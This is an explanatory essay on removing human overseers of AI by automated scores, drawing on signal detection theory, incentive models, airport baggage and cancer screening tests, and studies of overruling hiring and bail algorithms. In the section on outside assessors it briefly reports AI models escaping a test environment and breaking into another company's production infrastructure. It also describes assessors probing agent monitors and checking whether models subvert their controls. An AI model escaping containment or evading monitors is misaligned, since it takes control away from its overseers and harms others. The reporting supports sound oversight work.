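# Should overseers of AI be removable by automated metrics without human review?

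## Who oversees AI, and how a score can remove them

An overseer of AI is a person who checks what an AI system produces or does, and who can object to it, correct it or stop it. Organisations that employ overseers often measure their speed, their accuracy, how frequently they agree with colleagues or with the system, and how close they stay to a forecast. Some overseers are now subject to algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, discipline or dismiss workers. The dispute is over whether software may remove an overseer because of a score before any person has looked at the case.

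Suppose a company has a team of reviewers check the same 200 answers from an AI system, and 20 of the answers contain errors. Most of the team catch the same 8 errors and pass everything else. One reviewer catches those 8 and 8 more, but she also flags 2 correct answers. Her detection rate (the share of errors that she flags) is 80 percent, compared with 40 percent for most of her colleagues. Her false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers that she flags) is 2 in 180, or about 1 percent. Overall, she judges 194 answers correctly, 6 more than they do.

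But the company doesn't know which answers are wrong, so its software scores each reviewer on how often they agree with the majority. She disagrees with the majority on ten of 200 answers, so she scores 95 percent. The threshold is 96 percent, and her login stops working that night. If she had kept quiet about the eight extra errors, she would have scored 99 percent.

### The people who do the checking

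In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its behaviour creates a risk. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe, which an agreement score does not measure. They separate overseers by what they watch. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs, like a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic overseers follow a system across many tasks and have it retrained or redesigned when it drifts. Compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts.

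Most of the overseers an employer can easily score do their work in real time. Raters, often contractors on a task platform, grade the outputs of AI models, and developers use the grades to train and test the models. Content moderators decide whether posts flagged by software should stay up. Caseworkers approve or reject an algorithm's recommendations about a person's benefits or care. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override, and approving recommendations without checking them is called rubber-stamping.

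Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A caseworker is in that position if she is formally allowed to override the algorithm but loses her job for doing so often.

Software developers are now overseers too, since many of them supervise AI agents that write code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. Before the agent started, developers restricted what it could do or planned the task with it. They also watched it run and reviewed the result. They settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The sample is small and made up of heavy users, but it shows that an overseer's work can differ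 greatly from giving yes-or-no verdicts that software can count.

Safety staff at AI companies are mostly systemic overseers. They test models for dangerous abilities, build the monitors that watch AI agents inside the company, and argue about whether a model is fit for release.

### Outside assessors

Until 2026 outside groups mostly tested a model through an external interface before release, and saw little of how its developer used it internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two assessments that year in which outsiders had more access. In March a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days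 inside OpenAI, where models had escaped a test environment and broken into the production infrastructure of the company Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved, and the incident was so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The chief executives of both companies then promised outsiders access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team such access and that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have access and that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions within categories it set beforehand, and it decides what falls within them.

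OpenAI followed on November 16, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar conduct. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

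The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that last arrangement looks like contract work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he welcomes the programme but argues that it provides less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The best evidence for it comes from Transluce, one of the assessors, which states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

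AI companies plan to bring in more assessors. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

Much of an assessor's value to the public can come from disagreeing with the company. Anthropic's risk reports include a section on the danger that its models will automate research and development. METR assessed that section of the February 2026 report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR assessed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's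 Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Suppose someone had scored METR on agreement with the company's reports. It would have lost marks both times.

Scoring METR on accuracy would be no easier, because nobody knows the right answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to combine it.

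### Removal, veto and appeal

Automatic removal happens when a score triggers the end of an overseer's role, contract or account without a human decision. The reviewer's disabled login is an example. Transluce's departure from OpenAI after six weeks will not be, because that pilot ends on a set date and not because of a score. A harder case is a manager who receives a list of forty low scorers and approves all forty dismissals without opening a file. Human review means that someone with the authority and information to change an automated decision examines it. The manager examined nothing, so in substance the dismissals were still automatic.

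A predicted metric compares a person's work with a model's or market's forecast rather than with an observed outcome. For example, an employer might rate a care coordinator on how closely her patients' stays match the length an algorithm predicted. A coordinator who notices that a patient needs a longer stay and arranges it then scores worse. Grading forecasters on how their predictions turned out doesn't use a predicted metric, because it compares their forecasts with actual events. The reviewer's agreement score isn't a predicted metric either, because it compares her with colleagues, but it would become one if the company replaced the majority verdict with a second model's guess at what a good reviewer would say. An employer can avoid relying on either forecasts or colleagues' verdicts by using seeded test cases, which are items with known right answers planted among the ordinary work.

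A veto means that a person reviews a removal before it takes effect and can block it. Being able only to attach a comment while the software goes ahead is not a veto. A supervisor with a veto could read the ten answers on which the reviewer disagreed with the other reviewers, find eight real errors among them, and keep her on.

An appeal comes after removal, and the person removed has to start it. The reviewer writes in, someone with authority reads the ten answers, and her account reopens, perhaps after some weeks without pay. If her complaint only makes the software repeat the calculation, she has had no appeal. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI includes something close to an appeal. Transluce can take disagreements about access, redactions "or other conditions" to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's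 board. This gives the assessor human review on request, but it deals with the terms of work still under way. It would cover removal only if the parties chose to read "other conditions" that broadly.

Metric capture is the state in which overseers act to satisfy their score instead of finding the AI's errors. After seeing the reviewer removed, her colleagues might start to pass any doubtful answer that they expect the others to pass. This can look like diligence, because a captured reviewer may read every answer with great care. Guessing the majority's verdict takes attention, whereas rubber-stamping takes none. A reviewer can also move towards the majority without being captured. If she flags less because a colleague has shown her that her flags were mistaken, she is still looking for errors.

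### Four ways to connect a score to a removal

An organisation that scores its overseers can give the score more or less power over their jobs.

| Arrangement | What ends the role | When a person looks at the case |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by score alone | Software, once the score crosses a threshold | Never |
| Removal by score with a later appeal | Software, once the score crosses a threshold | Afterwards, if the overseer asks |
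| A score that flags while a person decides | A person, whom the score has alerted | Before removal |
| A person who decides on evidence independent of the score | A person, who has gathered other evidence | Before removal, whatever the score |

If a score alone decides removal, the company in the invented case loses its best reviewer and never learns of the eight errors. A later appeal could bring her back and reveal the errors, but only if she knows why she lost access and thinks an appeal is worth the trouble. A contractor who can sign up with another platform the same afternoon may well not appeal.

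When the score only flags an overseer for review, the value of that review depends largely on what the supervisor sees. A supervisor can judge the ten disputed answers if they are shown, but has little to judge from "95 percent, below threshold" and a button. If supervisors follow the flag every time, the score alone is still deciding who is removed. To give the supervisor independent evidence for the decision, the company could have two experts grade a sample of the reviewer's flags without telling them her score. This takes expert time for every overseer in question, so a platform with thousands of raters would hesitate to do it, while a company with six outside assessors would have less reason to hesitate.

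### Which roles a score is known to threaten

The clearest public evidence of score-based removal concerns raters, some of whom have lost projects or accounts when their scores fell. Some content moderators and caseworkers have also risked losing their jobs if they missed numerical targets, though it is often unclear whether a manager reviewed the case before any dismissal. There is no public evidence of score-based removal for developers who supervise coding agents, company safety staff or outside assessors.

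The split reflects the kind of work overseers do. A rater makes hundreds of similar judgements a week, and software can compare each one with someone else's. METR produces a handful of long reports a year on questions that have no reference answers to check against.

No AI laboratory is known to have disclosed a rule that removes safety staff or assessors by score. The terms Transluce lists cover access, payment, the choice of staff, the escalation of disputes and publication, but include no performance score or removal clause. OpenAI's protocols for all four assessors have headings for scope, on-site security, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication, but none for rating the assessors' performance. Charnock and colleagues sort the possible terms of an assessment into access rights, security, evaluator independence and legal protections, and they don't include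 a score either. This is only moderate evidence that no such rule exists, because the full contracts and the companies' internal staff appraisals are private.

Assessors face a different risk, that a person at the company they assess may decide to narrow or end their work for the company's own reasons. Before METR's team moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. That seems right for any voluntary arrangement, though a company that ended one after a critical report would have to do so publicly. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member before the pilot and decides every request for further access. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo Research was saying by early December that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, perhaps too much for the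 team to answer the questions it came with.

Human review does not protect an overseer if the reviewer answers to the organisation being overseen. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers and assessors agree on the terms before an assessment begins. A developer that refused a request for information would have to give the assessor its reasons, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

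## What a score can show about an overseer

An overseer who passes or flags outputs can mistakenly pass a wrong output or flag a correct one. Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research in the 1950s, counts these two mistakes separately. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring AI systems as this kind of task, in which the overseer gathers cues until she has enough evidence to step in.

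The theory assumes that every output arouses some suspicion in the overseer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but a clumsy correct answer can seem more suspicious than a polished wrong one. The overseer flags any output that exceeds her personal threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both her detection rate and her false-alarm rate.

To compare people whose thresholds differ, psychologists calculate a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

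d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z of 50 percent is 0 and z of 84 percent is about 1. An overseer who catches 80 percent of errors and flags 2 percent of correct outputs has a d′ of about 2.9. If she became more suspicious but no more skilled, she might catch 95 percent of errors and flag 10 percent of correct outputs. If she became more reluctant, she might catch 50 percent and flag 0.2 percent. In both cases her d′ would still be about 2.9, as long as her suspicion of correct and incorrect outputs follows normal curves with the same spread. A detection rate alone therefore can't separate how well she tells correct outputs from incorrect ones from how willing she is to flag them.

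### The overseer who checks nothing

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and 50 of them are wrong. Overseer A catches 80 percent of the errors and flags 2 percent of the correct decisions. Overseer B approves everything. A flags 40 errors and 19 correct decisions, so she agrees with the AI on the other 941, or 94.1 percent. B agrees with it 100 percent of the time. A rule that removes anyone below 95 percent agreement removes A and keeps B.

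Their ranking reverses when they are scored on accuracy. A judges 971 outputs correctly (the 40 errors she caught and the 931 correct outputs she passed), while B judges 950.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, 50 errors in 1,000 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Accuracy, 50 errors in 1,000 | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy, 10 errors in 1,000 | 97.8% | 99.0% |

An overseer who caught all 50 errors and never flagged a correct output would agree with the AI exactly 95.0 percent of the time, just enough to keep her job under the agreement rule. If the next batch contained 51 errors and she caught them all, she would lose it. The more errors the AI makes, the more the rule penalizes overseers who do the work properly.

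If the company measured accuracy instead, even perfectly, it could rank B, who checks nothing, above A. Suppose the AI improves and gets only 10 decisions in 1,000 wrong. A now catches 8 of the errors but also flags about 20 correct outputs, which makes her 97.8 percent accurate. B misses all 10 errors and is 99.0 percent accurate.

The point at which the ranking flips is easy to derive. Call the AI's error rate e, A's detection rate d and her false-alarm rate f. Her accuracy is e·d + (1 − e)(1 − f), and B's is 1 − e. A is ahead when

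e·d > (1 − e)·f, which means e > f / (d + f).

She is more accurate than B as long as she catches more errors than she raises false alarms. With d at 0.80 and f at 0.02, the break-even error rate is 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4 percent. If the AI makes fewer than about 24 errors in 1,000 decisions, B is more accurate.

This happens because accuracy treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose a missed error does w times as much harm. A is then ahead when w·e·d > (1 − e)·f. With 10 errors in 1,000, she overtakes B once w exceeds about 2.5. If w is 10, her 2 misses and 20 false alarms add up to about 40 points of harm, compared with 100 for B's 10 misses. The break-even error rate also falls to about 0.25 percent. If a false alarm takes a colleague two minutes to clear up and a missed error stops somebody's benefits, a w of 10 is probably too low.

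The weight also affects how suspicious an overseer should be. The more suspicious version of A catches 95 percent of errors and flags 10 percent of correct outputs. In the batch with 50 errors, she is about 90 percent accurate, which makes her less accurate than B. Yet she does less harm than the original A if a missed error is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. Software can apply a weight of 10 to every case, but someone has to choose that number.

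All of this requires the company to know which outputs were wrong. When it doesn't, it may compare overseers with each other, but an overseer's score can then depend heavily on who they are compared with. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2023) covers 83,265 sets of mammograms read in pairs by a group of 11 readers. The pairs' agreement scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.96 and varied more among pairs that had read few cases together.

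Seeded test cases avoid this difficulty, because the company planted the errors and knows where they are. They suit work with settled answers, such as finding a gun in a suitcase, but are much harder to write for a rater who judges which of two essays is better.

### A good overseer can fail by chance

Suppose the company plants 20 errors in each overseer's work every quarter and removes anyone who catches fewer than 14. An overseer who truly catches 80 percent of errors will find 16 on average, but she will find more in some quarters and fewer in others. If each planted error gives her an independent 80 percent chance, her chance of finding 13 or fewer is

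Σ (k = 0 to 13) C(20, k) · 0.8^k · 0.2^(20 − k) ≈ 0.087.

A good overseer who fails the test 8.7 percent of the time has a 1 − (1 − 0.087)⁴, or about 30 percent, chance of failing at least once in four quarterly tests. A company with 100 such overseers would expect to remove about 30 of them within a year. A weak overseer who truly catches only 60 percent of errors would still pass the same test one time in four.

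A longer test makes the good overseer much less likely to fail. With 100 planted errors and the same pass mark of 70 percent, she fails about 0.6 percent of the time. Another option is to act only after two failures in a row, which cuts her risk of removal over the year from 30 percent to about 2 percent but keeps a bad overseer in place for at least one more quarter.

Ordinary work provides even weaker evidence, because real errors may be rare. In *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014) calculated how many mammograms a doctor must read before anyone can be confident that she finds enough cancers. A doctor who detects 4.4 cancers per 1,000 women, the median in a large American dataset, would have to read 2,770 mammograms to show with 95 percent confidence that her rate was above 2.4, the level that marks the bottom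 tenth, and American doctors averaged only 1,777 a year.

The researchers then followed four doctors at one American practice for three years. Two scored below 2.4 in one of those years, but all four were clearly adequate over the three years combined. Four people are too few to tell how common such false alarms are, but the practice could easily have started correcting two doctors whose work was adequate.

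Burnside and colleagues also studied the recall rate, the share of women a doctor calls back for further tests. Only 120 mammograms were enough to show that a doctor with a typical recall rate was not recalling too many women. Because recalls are common and cancers are rare, a programme can tell whether a doctor recalls too many women much sooner than it can tell whether she misses cancers. An employer who wants a reliable number every month will therefore be tempted to use the recall rate. Similarly, where an AI is usually right, an employer can tell whether its overseer flags too many outputs sooner than whether she misses errors.

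### What people do once the score matters

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more broadly, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This can happen to agreement scores. While the scores have no consequences, a low score may well be a sign of a careless overseer, because someone who clicks at random often disagrees with the AI. Once the company removes low scorers, a careless overseer can approve everything and score 100 percent. The score then no longer distinguishes her from a careful colleague, and may rank her above one.

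Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the shift in effort with a model they published in 1991. An employee has more than one task, and the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose an overseer divides her effort between clearing cases (m), which the employer can count, and searching for errors (s), which it can't. She earns a fixed amount α plus a bonus β for each unit of m, and the strain of working depends on her total effort. Her payoff is

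α + β·m − C(m + s).

In the model, a worker doesn't mind a moderate amount of work. Without a bonus, she does that much and willingly divides it as her employer asks. With any bonus for clearing cases, each hour she moves from searching to clearing raises her pay and takes no extra effort, so she stops searching. A larger bonus makes her work harder, but all the extra effort goes into clearing cases. If the employer needs the searching done, it does better to pay a fixed wage, even if it can count cleared cases perfectly.

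Real overseers don't usually stop searching altogether. Many care whether a patient has cancer or a claimant gets her money, and the model would have to include that concern as a reward for s. The direction of the effect is still plausible. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs among the pressures that can undermine oversight.

The threat of removal puts the most pressure on overseers near the threshold. If the threshold is 95 percent agreement, an overseer at 99 percent can flag a few doubtful outputs and stay above it, but one at 95.2 percent may fall below it by flagging even one. If her score is that low because she caught real errors, the rule discourages her from catching more.

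Seeded test cases can make the measured task the same as the real task. If an overseer can't tell planted errors from ordinary ones, she can find the planted ones only by looking for errors everywhere. The planted items must therefore look like the real work, and the company must count false alarms as well as catches, or she can get a perfect score by flagging everything.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

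Airports have used such tests for years. In threat image projection (TIP), software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the machine immediately shows whether it had planted an item. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger reported in 2022 that many countries require TIP and that airports also use it to identify officers who detect too few threats. People are more likely to overlook things they rarely see, so a second purpose of TIP is to give screeners threats to find.

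Early results on individual scores were mixed. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, reasoned that if a score measured skill, screeners who did well on even-numbered days should also do well on odd-numbered days. Among 333 screeners of cabin baggage, the correlation between odd-day and even-day scores was only 0.33 after seven months of data. Among 74 screeners of checked baggage, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen.

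The two tests differed in ways that probably explain the gap. The cabin screeners found nearly all the planted items, so their scores differed little. The software also inserted each item at random into a passing bag, which made some items far harder to see than others. The checked-baggage test used harder images of whole bags, prepared in advance. Half of those bags were harmless, so Hofer and Schwaninger could count false alarms too. In the cabin test they could only count how often screeners raised an alarm when the software had planted nothing, which ranged from 0 to 19 percent of bags. Some of those alarms may have been for real prohibited items. But a screener who raises the alarm more readily will tend to find more planted threats, even without being better at telling threats from harmless items.

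In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) measured the reliability of scores for 728 cabin screeners at one European airport, using about 1.2 million planted items. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. At a reliability of 0.7, 30 percent of the variation is noise. Buser and colleagues cite textbook advice that a score's reliability should be at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before the score has consequences for an individual.

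A screener needed to see 125 planted items on average for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Screeners saw about 345 in half a year, which is enough for a reliability of 0.8 but not for the ideal of 0.9. The required numbers grew over the four years. By the last half-year, a screener needed 324 items to reach 0.8, and 82 percent of screeners had seen fewer. Nobody had seen the 728 needed for 0.9.

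The researchers found that reliability followed a standard rule, the Spearman–Brown formula. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

This formula gives a reliability of about 0.27 for a quarterly test with 20 planted items at this airport, taking k as 20/125 and r as 0.7. Nearly three quarters of the variation in screeners' scores would have been noise.

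Reliability fell over time because the test could no longer distinguish between screeners as more of them approached a perfect score. They may have become better at the job, or they may have learned to recognise the planted images, and Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. The second is plausible because screeners in earlier research by Riz à Porta and colleagues judged about a third of the planted images to look unrealistic. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of its images every year, which evidently did not keep the test hard enough.

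TIP scores did predict how well screeners performed in the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50 percent better odds of finding the item. But screeners found a smaller share of items in the covert tests, 79 percent, than in TIP, so a 90 percent TIP score doesn't mean that a screener would find 90 percent of real threats. The study also has no proper false-alarm rates, because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which simply contained too much liquid.

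A low TIP score usually leads to more training. European Union rules require it for screeners who score below a threshold, according to Buser and colleagues, and these screeners often have to recertify before they may screen bags again. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. Suspension from screening is serious, but the screener gets another chance to show what she can do.

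### Test sets in cancer screening

Britain's breast screening service tests its mammogram readers separately from their daily work. All must take part in PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). Its test sets come out twice a year and typically contain 60 difficult cases. PERFORMS collects anonymised cases from screening centres, and expert radiologists judge whether each is suitable. Readers see straight away how their decisions compare with the experts', and later how their results compare with those of their peers nationally.

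Because readers know that they are being tested, a test set can't show how carefully they do their ordinary work. But it contains many more cancers than they would otherwise see in the same time, and the organisers know the outcomes. *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025) used a test set in which biopsies had confirmed the cancers and the women in the normal cases had gone three years without developing the disease.

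That study gave the test to 110 readers in six countries. The average reader detected 73.6 percent of the cancers, and individual results ran from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers counted a reader's detection rate as an outlier only if it fell below the 25th percentile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. That put the cut-off at 19.4 percent, and three readers fell below it. Two other readers were outliers because they recalled too many healthy women.

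A rule that strict hardly ever flags a good reader by mistake. The test contained 18 breasts with cancer, and a reader counted as an outlier only if they found three or fewer. If the cases are equally hard, a reader with an average detection rate has less than a one in a million chance of scoring that low. But a reader who truly finds only 40 percent of cancers would go unflagged about 97 percent of the time. Test organisers can reduce wrongful flags by lowering the pass mark, but then they miss more of the readers who most need help.

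Michalopoulou and colleagues say that performance on such test sets correlates with performance in live screening, but that a low score is a flag for further investigation and doesn't necessarily mean poor practice. When a reader in the British scheme falls to outlier level, the organisers contact her and offer targeted support and training. The English programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (updated in 2024) tells services to compare test results with real-life data every year. At her annual appraisal, a reader discusses her recall rate, her cancer detection rate, the share of her recalls that turn out to be cancer, and the cancers she missed that a colleague caught. Training centres offer individual tuition to radiologists with a specific problem.

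Looking at several measures together makes it harder to mistake a change in threshold for a change in skill. *Applying the “positive predictive value–recall diagram” to monitor performance* (2025), on Dutch breast screening, makes this case for recall rate, detection rate and the share of recalls that prove to be cancer. Training can move the threshold in either direction. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists took a test set with immediate feedback and then a second set. Their detection rate was 11.4 percent higher on the second set, but they also recalled more healthy women, and one overall measure of their ability to distinguish abnormal cases from normal ones got worse. The sets contained different cases, which may explain part of the change. In 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set designed to reduce unnecessary recalls.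 Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, found that the recall rate on the next ordinary test was significantly lower than before.

England's newer lung screening programme has its own test, PERFECTS, and its response to a bad result also depends on how bad the result is. The organisers may only monitor a mild outlier in the next round, while a severe outlier may have to retake the test and discuss it with the responsible radiologist.

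The company that reports about 85 percent of the programme's scans also scores its radiologists every quarter on their real work. Babar, Selby and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company, describe the scoring in *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program*. Cancers are too rare to measure a detection rate each quarter, so the company tracks how often each radiologist refers a patient for further discussion. Since nobody yet knows which decisions were right, it has to assume that a rate closer to the average is better. Babar and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, which also makes an agreement score dangerous.

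A radiologist who reads 125 scans in a quarter and whose true referral rate is 5 percent will often score about 2 percentage points higher or lower by chance. The company therefore takes formal action only when someone exceeds a national limit in two consecutive quarters. If the chance of a false breach in one quarter is 5 percent, the chance of two in a row is 0.25 percent, provided the quarters are independent. They may not be, because a radiologist who covers an area with sicker patients will have sicker patients next quarter too. Babar and colleagues acknowledge that a radiologist can follow the protocol correctly and still exceed the limit.

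So before it decides what to do, the company has a specialist reread the last 25 cases of the type the radiologist referred too often. The national referral limits catch only people who refer too many patients, so to look for missed disease, the company also has a second radiologist check a random 5 percent of the scans the first one passed as clear. A reader who imitated overseer B would have an excellent referral rate, and only the random check would be likely to expose her.

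Babar and colleagues report that radiologists have tended to return to normal levels after the review and feedback. Some of them would have done so anyway, because people with unusually high scores in one period tend to score closer to the average in the next.

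## The case for removal without human review

Before the lung screening company acts on a radiologist's score, a specialist rereads 25 of her cases. The case for automatic removal is that a human step like this often makes the decision worse. Scores predict people's performance better than managers do, and managers who overrule a score do worse on average. Managers also want to keep their friends and get rid of their critics. An overseer may therefore be safer under a fixed rule, announced in advance and applied by software, than under a boss who can decide her case as he pleases.

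Two large studies of people overruling scores, one in hiring and one in bail decisions, support parts of this argument. Neither study concerns the removal of overseers.

### Scores against managers' judgement

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms adopted an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on which answers had predicted success in the job. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

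The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25 percent longer. That is valuable to an employer whose typical worker spends the first weeks in paid training and leaves after 99 days.

An overseer's score may have no such link to results. The company that sold the hiring test could check its ratings against what workers later did, but there is no comparable check for an agreement score. Defenders of automatic removal can reply that it should use a better score. Airport screeners' results on planted images, for example, did predict how they performed in covert tests. But the argument then applies only to overseers whose mistakes someone can establish, and even among them, a person who approves everything can get a higher accuracy score than one who catches errors.

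### When people overrule the score

After the firms adopted the test, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions possible in their applicant pool.

A manager might make an exception because an applicant interviewed brilliantly, or because they support the same football team. The researchers' model covers both reasons. A manager's satisfaction with a hire is

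(1 − k)·a + k·b,

where a is the worker's value to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the manager, and k is the weight he gives to b. A manager with a k of zero overrules the test only when he knows something it missed, so his exceptions should turn out well. A manager with a high k makes more exceptions, and they turn out worse. In the data, managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less long.

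The records show who started work but not who received an offer, so some managers may have hired yellow applicants only after green ones had turned them down. But the result held in pools that had at least as many green applicants as hires. Where the researchers had data on output, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, so they do not appear to have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. Green and yellow applicants who were passed over for a red candidate but hired later from the same pool stayed 12 to 14 percent longer than the red candidates.

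Bail judges gained even less from overriding an algorithm's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode the recommendation in 18 percent of cases.

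It is hard to tell whether they were right, because a jailed defendant can't miss court. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers extrapolated from those judges' results to estimate what would happen if every defendant went free. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that no judge did badly merely for being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm.

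An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, but seem to have made better use of facts it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight than the others to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, and less to demographic factors such as race.

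Bail judges are overseers, so the study also counts against some forms of automatic removal. A court that removed judges for overriding too often would lose some of the few who improve on the algorithm. It would also struggle to identify these better judges by their results. Judges heard about 610 cases each on average, and most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show how well they performed.

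Defenders of automated removal can argue that if a company can't tell which managers would improve on a score, it may do best to let none of them overrule it. Whether that is right depends on how accurate a manager must be to improve on the score. Suppose software selects 100 overseers for removal, of whom 80 are poor and 20 are good. Without review, the company makes 20 mistakes by removing the good ones. If a manager reinstates 30 people at random, about 6 will be good and 24 poor, so the company will make about 38 mistakes by removing 14 good overseers and keeping 24 poor ones. If 18 of the 30 are good, it will make 14 mistakes.

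Review reduces the number of mistakes only if more than half of the people reinstated are good. But losing a good overseer may do more damage than keeping a poor one. If it is c times as bad, review helps when the share of good people among those reinstated exceeds

1 / (1 + c).

If c is 3, a manager needs to be right only a little more than a quarter of the time. c could easily be that high for an overseer who catches errors that all her colleagues miss.

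A manager who reviews a removal can also check the overseer's disputed answers, whereas the hiring managers and judges had to predict how strangers would behave. He loses this advantage if he approves removals without checking. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled and complex work, and that the managers they studied generally didn't supervise the people they hired.

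### Friends, critics and a hostile boss

A manager who judges people well may still have bad motives. He may go easy on an overseer he recruited, or want to remove one whose objections delay his product. Judges' decisions shift with their circumstances too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so the pressure of the election did not make them better at using the algorithm.

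A fixed rule could protect an overseer from a manager looking for a pretext to dismiss them. If a company announces in January that reviewers lose their role only if they score below 96 percent, a manager can't dismiss a reviewer who scores 97 in June.

But the manager may have chosen the score. If he knows which reviewer objects most, he can propose a rule based on agreement that would remove her. Defenders can answer that someone independent should write the rule and that nobody should be able to change it during the year. This would help, though an independent author might still choose agreement because it is easy to measure.

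The protection also comes from the word "only". The reviewer on 97 percent is safe because the rule forbids the company to remove anyone above the threshold, and she would be just as safe if a manager had to confirm every removal below it. If the company can still dismiss her for other reasons, automatic removal doesn't protect her and adds another way for her to lose her job. Fear of a hostile boss therefore justifies limiting the grounds for removal, but not dropping human review.

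Automatic removal prevents favouritism towards low scorers, because no manager has to confirm it and so none can spare a friend who scores 90 percent. How much this matters depends on how many poor overseers managers would otherwise protect, which neither the hiring study nor the bail studies can show.

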